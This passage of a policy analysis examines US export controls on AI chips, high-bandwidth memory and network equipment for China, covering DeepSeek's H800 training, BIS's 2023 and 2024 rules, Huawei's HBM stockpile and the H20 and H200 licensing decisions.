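It is harder to measure how much the slower links delayed DeepSeek's training. A clean comparison would need the same run on 2,048 H100s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) allows a rough one. Its formulas, which use the size of a model and the amount of training text, predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3. DeepSeek's total was about 12 per cent higher, so the slower links evidently did not ruin the run. But the prediction also depends on an assumed speed per chip, and an error in that assumption could easily hide or exaggerate the time lost to communication.

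DeepSeek saved money mainly by doing less arithmetic, and an H100 cluster would have had the same saving, so the low price of the run is weaker evidence than it looks. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

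The worst bottleneck was traffic between machines, which DeepSeek's engineers worked hardest on. The rule did not create this problem. Each machine had eight InfiniBand adapters running at the normal 400 Gb/s, and a team using H100s with the same adapters would have faced the same bottleneck. Of the choices listed above, only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism clearly follows from Nvidia's change to the chip.

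DeepSeek's overlap could hide almost no additional delay, because communication already took about as long as calculation. If the InfiniBand links had run at half the speed, communication would have taken about twice as long as calculation, and the same design would have needed nearly twice the time even with perfect scheduling. DeepSeek could have redesigned the model again, for instance by sending each token to fewer machines, but at some point such changes would probably make the model worse.

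The run also used only 2,048 chips, a modest cluster even then, so it is poor evidence of how H800s would perform in a cluster a hundred times larger.

### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement rule on 17 October 2023. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" as a test to public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The rule itself gives a more specific reason, which is that BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". That passage does not name the A800 and H800, but the description fits them well.

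This was before DeepSeek released V3, so BIS did not need that example to conclude that the test had failed.

Dropping the bandwidth test made the control stricter, because slow links no longer exempted a powerful chip. Computing power alone was now enough for a chip to be controlled, so the rule covered the A800 and H800 even though the performance threshold stayed at 4,800.

A company had asked BIS to explain how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", and BIS replied in the rule that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But the new text of 3A090 has no such test. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, or BIS may have meant the less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, which kept its limit of 150 GB/s. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry rather than BIS's reply.

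### How to calculate total processing performance

Companies had also complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation". BIS therefore replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP), which measures much the same thing more precisely:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. Nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model consists of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

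An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. When different number lengths give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, but the rule excludes those speeds.

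### Performance density

Buyers can get around a limit on the computing power of each chip by using more chips. If a chip with a TPP of 4,800 needs a licence, a customer could order two with a TPP of 2,400 and connect them. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with non-planar transistors, which are more modern.

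The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 8. Both exceed the main limit of 5.92. The smaller chip's designer would have to spread the same computing power over more than 405 square millimetres to get below that limit, and over more than 1,500 to fall outside the entry altogether. A silicon wafer yields fewer chips of that size, so each costs more, and the customer would still need two to match the computing power of one restricted chip.

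The thresholds for data-centre chips form two tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |
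| Anything lower | | Outside 3A090 |

A seller who notifies BIS has to wait up to 25 days, after which the government either lets the sale proceed or requires a licence application.

BIS also had to replace the protection that the bandwidth test had given gaming cards. The new rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Companies can export more powerful ones to China after notifying BIS. The design-and-marketing test is less objective than a link speed because it depends partly on how a company describes its product, and BIS asked for suggestions on how to define it better.

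The new rule was much harder to get around on computing power. The H800, which the 2022 rule allowed, matched the H100 on the arithmetic that AI models use. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before more recent policy changes.

But the new rule did not limit how fast an uncontrolled chip could exchange data, or how many such chips a buyer could connect. Its performance density threshold makes it more expensive to replace one large chip with several small ones, but does not restrict how well the small ones work together.

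### Interconnect or the threshold

One interpretation of the episode is that interconnect is a poor target for export controls. Nvidia halved the bandwidth of its chips' links and still had a product that Chinese companies wanted. DeepSeek's engineers then found ways to need less bandwidth and published them, so other teams can use them too. Researchers have since developed methods for training across separate sites over far slower links. No comparable method makes up for a shortage of computing power, although better algorithms reduce the need for that as well.

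Link speed is also awkward to regulate because its effect depends heavily on the job and the software. TPP is a cruder measure of usefulness than it appears, but a chip with half the TPP does take roughly twice as long to do the same arithmetic.

The other interpretation is that BIS chose a bad test. The test covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing whichever feature mattered less to its customers. The bandwidth limit was the speed of the A100, already a fast chip, so the A800 kept two thirds of the original link speed and the H800 kept 44 per cent. The test also applied only to the chip, so buyers could still connect their machines with the best adapters and switches.

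If BIS had tried to fix the test by letting either condition alone trigger control, any chip with at least 600 GB/s of data transfer would have needed a licence. That would have included the chips in ordinary data-centre switches, which carry far more than that. The rule would then have controlled network equipment, which BIS said it did not intend.

BIS could have set a lower limit. It evidently thought a strict enough limit might work, because it asked for comments on one in the 2023 rule. In its example, a set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but no more than 1 GB/s could pass between the set and anything outside it in at least one direction. Devices in the set would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys in tamper-proof hardware. A product limited in this way could be exempt from 3A090.

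The difference from the 2022 test is very large. With one 400 Gb/s adapter per chip, 256 H800s can send 12,800 GB/s to the rest of a cluster. At 1 GB/s, sets arranged in a large ring would need about 280 seconds to combine the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model, instead of 5.6 seconds. Scheduling could not hide so long a delay in an ordinary training run, where the chips exchange gradients at every update, but methods that exchange them less often might avoid much of it.

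The 2022 limit might also have become stricter with time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. A chip four times as fast as the H800, with the same links, would finish its calculations in a quarter of the time but wait just as long for its data. BIS withdrew the limit after one generation of chips, before this imbalance could grow.

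Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing power than the H800 but had the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which suggests that Nvidia's customers valued bandwidth.

On balance, the second interpretation fits the evidence better. The 2022 rule slowed one kind of link by about half and left the links between machines alone, so its failure is little evidence of how a much lower limit, or one on the whole network, would work. But DeepSeek's experience shows how strict any such limit would have to be at a minimum. A good engineering team can probably work around a limit that only doubles the time for an exchange of data, so the limit would have to be strict enough to still work after the team's next redesign.

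## The 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, BIS began to require licences for exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. BIS's 2022 controls had not covered memory. HBM does none of an AI model's arithmetic, so the 2024 control is the closest precedent for restricting other supporting parts, such as switches and optical transceivers.

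Chinese companies bought millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory before they had to stop. But by 2026, memory had become the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make.

### Why a fast processor needs fast memory

Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies (single pieces of silicon) and wiring them together vertically. The stacks sit next to the processor on a base layer, where thousands of tiny wires connect them to it. Ordinary memory sits farther away and has far fewer wires, so it delivers data more slowly.

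For example, Huawei's Ascend 950PR and Ascend 950DT chips have the same processor, according to Epoch AI, but different memory. The 950DT has HBM that supplies 4,000 GB/s, while the 950PR has memory, probably not HBM, that supplies 1,600 GB/s.

If either chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters for one user, with each parameter stored in one byte, it has to read all 70 GB from memory for every token. Each token also requires about 140 billion operations, which take the processor 0.14 milliseconds at its rated speed. Reading the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT and 44 on the 950PR, so both processors spend over 99 per cent of the time waiting for memory.

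Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can then produce a token for each user. By the same arithmetic, the 950DT needs about 125 simultaneous users to reach its rated speed, and the 950PR needs more than 300. In practice both need more, because each chip must also store and read a record of every conversation. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts. During that step the chip handles many tokens together, so slow memory reduces its speed less.

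This problem grows with each generation of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their speed on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth about 8-fold. HBM also makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate cited by the Washington think tank CSIS in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

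### The threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added the control as paragraph 3A090.c of the entry for advanced AI chips. The paragraph covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of the memory stack or package divided by its area.

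A stack of HBM2, which dates from 2016, has 1,024 data connections that each carry 2 Gb/s, or 256 GB/s in all. It covers about 92 square millimetres, so its density is 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8, which is above the limit. A stack of the newer HBM3E carries around 1,200 GB/s on about 121 square millimetres, for a density of about 10. These areas are approximate, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* notes that the areas used in the official calculation are unknown. The uncertainty hardly matters, because BIS set the limit low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production.

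As in its 2023 chip rule, BIS measured density so that a designer cannot avoid the limit by replacing one large stack with several small ones. The test applies to any dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary kind of working memory, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a maker cannot avoid the limit by inventing a new format. Consumer memory falls well below the limit.

CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3 rather than 2. The higher figure belongs to an exception to the licence requirement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. Memory with a density between 2 and 3.3, which would include the HBM2 stack above, can go to China without a licence on strict conditions:

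- The seller must be based in the United States or an allied country, and must sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The memory must go straight to the plant that packages it with the processor, and the finished chip must normally fall below the limits for AI chips.
- If the packaging plant is Chinese-owned, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the memory units in them. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent stops further shipments until the seller has explained it.

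### Packaged memory and Korean factories

The control does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. BIS judges such a product as a chip, by its total processing performance and performance density. Without this exclusion, every AI chip with HBM would need a licence, however weak its processor. A stack attached only to a control chip still counts as memory. In a separate measure, BIS later limited memory bandwidth in some chip licences.

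This leaves a gap, because a package with a weak processor and several stacks of HBM can fall below the limits for AI chips and still contain memory that its seller could not have exported separately.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a control on American exports alone would have achieved little. BIS extended the control to foreign-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to entry 3A090 was enough to bring foreign-made stacks under this existing rule when they meet its product and buyer conditions. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean producers, make their memory with American equipment, which gives the United States a legal basis for applying the rule to them without any change in South Korean law.

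A seller needs a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. BIS reviews applications to supply Chinese companies under a presumption of denial.

### Why the control looked likely to work

Three companies dominate the world's HBM supply. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of global revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron, an American company, 18 per cent, according to figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). BIS could therefore cut off nearly all legal supply by controlling three sellers, all based in the United States or an allied country and all with a lot to lose from breaking American law.

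The threshold was also easy to apply, because an exporter can calculate a stack's bandwidth density from its data sheet and dimensions without asking how the customer will use it. The 2022 bandwidth limit was just as easy to measure, but Nvidia could drop below it and still sell a useful chip. Memory makers can't do the same, because a stack slow enough to fall below the limit of 2 is not much use as HBM.

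China had no HBM source of its own. BIS justified the control partly by saying that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, that found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The control's main weakness was the sellers' incentive to keep supplying China. According to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Samsung was struggling to qualify as a supplier to Nvidia, and China took about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) published his remarks the day after the control was announced.

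### Thirteen million stacks

BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. Schneider predicted in the same discussion that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay, saying Samsung held stock of HBM2E, an older type that Nvidia and other large buyers no longer wanted.

The prediction seems to have been right. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement and the deadline. At about eight stacks per chip, the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. That month's deliveries alone were enough for about 875,000, more than the roughly 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that Huawei made in 2025.

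Buyers also had warning, because officials and the press had signalled the ban for nine months, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. SemiAnalysis, which campaigns for tighter controls, is the source of both this claim and the stockpile figures, but Epoch AI also finds that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of HBM in 2024 and 2025.

After the deadline, some sellers used the gap for packaged memory. Patel and colleagues report that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with chips that did not work but contained HBM. The memory was presumably their only valuable part. Because the companies' revenue returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believe that this trade stopped after they exposed it, but they do not rule out other routes. Reuters' sources describe a continuing unofficial market in which HBM can cost several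 times the normal price.

### Chinese production in 2026

China's best hope of replacing the imports is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.

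Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to make 400 units to get 100 good ones, while SK Hynix has to make about 143. One of Reuters' sources also said that the product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A company would be unlikely to start production with such low yields and performance unless its customers were desperate for memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

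Export controls are only part of the reason for the slow start. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used 5,000 of its monthly capacity of 265,000 wafers for HBM. They expect that to rise to about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. A worldwide shortage had made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM, and ordinary memory brought in about 99 per cent of CXMT's 2025 revenue. The company could probably have made more HBM sooner if it had accepted lower profits, and the Chinese government may yet push it to do so.

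### How much the control reduced Huawei's output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected Chinese HBM production to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and estimated that Huawei could make more than five million with unlimited memory.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, about five times that forecast:

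| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast was close on Chinese HBM, which supports about 240,000 chips, but was wrong overall because the stockpile lasted longer than expected and Huawei built half of its chips without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in a chip that does one part of the work well and the rest poorly.

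Huawei's 2026 output has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures imply that an Ascend 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. The five million 910Cs that Huawei could have made with enough memory would therefore have equalled about four million H100s, or 17 per cent of Nvidia's output. On that comparison, the memory shortage reduced Huawei's output by more than three quarters.

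The figure of five million is probably too high as an estimate of the control's effect. It assumes that all of China's most advanced chip-making capacity went to Ascend processors and that there was enough memory for all of them. Even without the control, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia's suppliers for HBM in a worldwide shortage. The same rule also restricted some of the equipment for making HBM, so part of CXMT's difficulty may be due to the equipment restrictions rather than the control on HBM itself.

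Other evidence suggests that the control hurt China. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and HBM-making equipment. The request did not include lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose, though the worldwide memory shortage must account for some of the increase.

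### Whether it came too late

BIS controlled AI chips in October 2022 and HBM 26 months later. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy an H100 could legally buy the memory for a Chinese substitute. Huawei's production in 2025 depended largely on HBM it had bought by the deadline, so the control had little effect in its first year.

Critics also note that BIS left CXMT off its list of restricted buyers, even though it added 140 other companies on the day it announced the HBM control. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be listed. It was still not on the list as of September 2025, and according to Patel and colleagues, it could still buy leading machines for making the vertical connections in HBM from Japanese suppliers.

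The delay was damaging, but it only postponed the control's effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its stockpile in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese HBM alone its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Each finished chip needs eight of these memory parts, so a stockpile runs down quickly. Stockpiled switches and transceivers would stay useful for longer, because a buyer can install them and use them for years.

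The control's value will also fall as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, and that by then Huawei's weak processors, more than its HBM supply, will increasingly hold it back. If BIS had acted in 2022, it would have had about two more years in which China had neither a stockpile of HBM nor a domestic producer.

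## The H20 and H200 licensing decisions

BIS's control on high-bandwidth memory does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, and Nvidia's H20 was the most important product to benefit. The chip was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory and fast links. Nvidia sold it freely in China until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence because of the chip's bandwidth. The government reversed course three months later, and in January 2026 it opened a way for Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 in China.

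The H20 and H200 decisions were both about chips, but the government based the H20 restriction on a rule about supercomputers. That rule already covers some network equipment, and BIS can extend it to other network equipment without changing the control list.

### How the H20 stayed below the 2023 limits

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and, with the same area of silicon as the H100, a performance density of about 2.9. The 2023 rule would have covered the H20 if its TPP had reached 2,400 or its density 3.2, so Nvidia could export it without applying for a licence or notifying BIS.

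The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Its NVLink bandwidth is the same 900 GB/s, counting both directions, and its memory is faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. This makes it poor for most training but good for inference (running a finished model), which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. That estimate dates from November 2023, before the chip went on sale, so it is based on specifications rather than tests.

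The Institute for Progress argued that inference had become part of developing a model. Companies use existing models to write training text for new ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and generating the attempts can take most of the computing. A rule based only on arithmetic performance did not account for this use of inference.

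### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China or to companies based there. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in an investor filing that the requirement also covered any other circuits "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Fidelity). Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also applied to the MI308, a similar chip from AMD.

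The filing did not give numerical limits, but Intel gave some to its Chinese customers. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, lists three thresholds, and a chip that reached any one of them needed a licence:

| Measure | Reported threshold | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | About 1,030 GB/s |
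| Both together | 1,700 GB/s | About 5,030 GB/s |

The H20's input-output figure combines the bandwidth of NVLink and of the chip's connection to the rest of its machine, counting both directions as BIS did in 2022. If the reported thresholds use the same method, the H20's links alone would not have triggered the license requirement. Its memory bandwidth, however, was almost three times the limit.

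This test fixed the main flaw in the 2022 bandwidth limit, which Nvidia had avoided by slowing the links. Under the 2025 thresholds, a chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,000 GB/s of input-output bandwidth would pass the first two tests but fail the third, which limits combined bandwidth. Designers could therefore offset slower memory with faster links, or the reverse, only up to a fairly low total.

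Read literally, the phrase "any other circuits" in Nvidia's description of the letter could include switch chips. One Ethernet switch on PNY's 2023 list has 32 ports at 400 Gb/s, which together carry 3,200 GB/s counting both directions, about three times the H20's interconnect bandwidth. BIS probably did not mean to cover the chip inside that switch, since it had written in 2023 that it did not intend its chip controls to apply to telecommunications equipment, and Nvidia attributed its $5.5 billion charge to the H20.

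After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced in July 2025 that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. BIS didn't have to amend a regulation to impose the restriction or to reverse it. The policy could therefore change quickly, but other companies had little idea what the rule would be a few months later.

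### What counts as a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the supercomputer rule in October 2022, together with the first chip controls. Under its *Definitions of Terms*, a supercomputer is a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That volume is enough for 400 racks of the size that BIS gives as an example.

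These limits are low for AI. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach 200 petaflops and take up around 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles between racks. It estimated from press reports of $16 billion in orders that three Chinese companies were about to receive 1.3 million H20s, which they would have had to split among almost 500 clusters to keep each one below the limit. It argued that companies rarely build many small clusters when they can build a few large ones, so BIS had good reason to stop the whole order.

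The calculation depends on what counts as arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress used the chip's speed in TF32, a format that rounds 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. The H20 reaches 74 teraflops in that format but only 44 on full 32-bit numbers. If only full 32-bit arithmetic counts, the limit is about 4,500 chips. The order would still have filled almost 300 clusters of that size, so the argument holds either way.

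The choice of number format matters more for the Institute for Progress's claim that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the rule. An H800 reaches about 67 teraflops on full 32-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips totaled about 137 petaflops, below the limit. Counted in TF32, the same cluster had about 1,000 petaflops. The evidence against Tencent, one of the three buyers, is also indirect. Its published code mentions H20s, but for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. The Institute for Progress inferred the cluster's size from how long the main training would otherwise have taken.

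The definition sets no minimum network speed. A note to it describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of computing cores "connected in parallel with networking technology", but a cluster with slow links counts the same as one with fast links, as long as its machines work as one system. By the Institute for Progress's own figures, an owner could also exceed the volume limit, and so fall outside the definition, by spreading 2,700 H20s over 2.7 times the usual space. Optical links reach far enough to make this practical, though BIS might treat such a layout as evasion.

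### Switches and adapters for supercomputers

An exporter needs a licence for certain goods if it knows, or has reason to believe, that they will go into a supercomputer in China, even if all the supercomputer's chips are Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lists these goods by classification number, with one list for chips and another for computers, electronic assemblies and components. Neither list includes 5A991, the number that PNY gives for Nvidia's Ethernet and InfiniBand switches. This part of the rule therefore does not require an American company to get a licence to ship such a switch to a Chinese supercomputer, regardless of port speed.

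Both lists include 5A002, the entry for encryption products, and 5A992, the entry for more lightly controlled encryption products, so an adapter classified under either needs a licence. An exception normally lets many encryption products go to Chinese civilian buyers without individual licences, but no exception applies to goods for a supercomputer.

Cluster builders who don't need encryption in the adapter can often avoid the licence requirement by choosing a different version of the same product with the same bandwidth. PNY lists one 200 Gb/s Ethernet adapter under 5A002 or 5A991, depending on the version, and lists Nvidia's ConnectX-6 InfiniBand adapters of the same speed under 5A991.

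A switch chip sold on its own may need a licence even when the finished switch does not. Selling a chip classified under 3A991 for use in a Chinese supercomputer requires a licence. Any modern data-centre switch chip far exceeds that entry's threshold of 150 GB/s, counting both directions, so the requirement applies if the maker classifies the chip under 3A991 rather than as telecommunications equipment. A foreign factory that puts such a chip into a switch could face a stricter rule than an American company that exports the complete switch.

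If BIS moved switches from the telecommunications chapter to the computer chapter, under 4A003 or even the lightly controlled 4A994, the supercomputer rule would cover them immediately. The instructions for licence applications offer some support for keeping switches where they are. In CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an online copy of the regulations, computer-related equipment with local area network functions "will be evaluated" against the telecommunications chapter. The control list's note includes the word "also", which leaves room for a second test under 4A003.g. The instructions omit that word, but they carry less weight than the list.

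BIS can close the gap without reclassifying anything. The supercomputer rule allows it to inform a company that a licence is required for "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress urged BIS to use this power against the H20, and Nvidia's account of the April letter closely matches the rule. BIS could send Nvidia and its competitors similar letters about switches. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have to identify every important seller or publish the requirement as an amendment to the rules.

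Even then, BIS might not refuse every sale. It reviews applications for Chinese supercomputers under a presumption of denial, but switches to case-by-case review when a foreign product does the same job and needs no licence under the rule. Foreign availability would matter more for network equipment than it did for the H20, because companies in several countries make Ethernet switches and adapters.

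### Military buyers and the Entity List

The military end-use rule restricts exports to the Chinese armed forces, but it leaves out most fast networking equipment because it applies only to a fixed list of goods. The list, as it appeared in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* in August 2026, includes 5A991 equipment only if it is built for temperatures below −54 °C or above 124 °C, is a radio using a particular signalling method, or is one of certain phased-array antennas. An ordinary data-centre switch is none of these, so an American company could sell one to a Chinese military data centre without a licence unless another rule applied.

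The list also omits 5A002, so the rule adds nothing to the existing controls on encryption adapters. It includes 5A992 and 3A991 without such limits. A switch chip classified under 3A991 would again need a licence that the finished switch does not need.

Some other end-use rules are much broader. The prohibitions on supplying nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General provisions*, apply to items under the regulations generally. A similar rule covers military intelligence organisations. These rules can cover a switch or a cable, but only if the seller knows about the use, which is hard to establish when a data centre serves many users.

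The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of restricted buyers. BIS's *Control Policy* (2023) says that each entry specifies which goods need a licence. For many Chinese companies, including Huawei, the entry covers all items subject to the regulations, so a seller needs a licence regardless of the goods' classification, for a 5A991 switch as well as an AI chip. In October 2022, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, because of their work on supercomputers.

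| Product | For a supercomputer in China | For a Chinese military user | For a listed company whose entry covers all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch under 5A991 | No licence unless BIS requires one | No licence except for special types | Licence |
| Adapter under 5A002 | Licence | No additional requirement | Licence |
| Adapter under 5A992 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Switch chip, if under 3A991 | Licence | Licence | Licence |

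The main weakness of the Entity List is that it restricts companies by name, and a Chinese company can set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can list it. In 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, but then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. During the suspension, an unlisted subsidiary could buy a switch that its parent could not, as long as the seller did not know the switch was going to the parent.

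The Entity List is the broadest existing control on network equipment, and the supercomputer rule could become as broad if BIS used its letters to sellers. Neither sets a limit on the equipment's speed. An unlisted Chinese cloud company could still buy American switches for a large cluster, provided BIS had not told the seller to stop.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s.

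BIS put the new policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, falls just within these limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well above both.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to meet several conditions, which CustomsMobile's copy of the application rules sets out:

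- The computing power sent to China and Macau must be no more than 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch. If Nvidia had sold 800,000 H200s for use in the United States, for example, it could send up to 400,000 to China.
- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export.
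- The seller must describe the buyer's security, list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, and certify that no military or restricted user will have access.

The testing requirement also lets the United States tax the sales, because TSMC makes these processors in Taiwan and the seller has to import them for testing before sending them to China. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 25 per cent tariff that President Trump imposed on such imports the day after BIS released the rule. The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X.

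### Interconnect bandwidth has no ceiling

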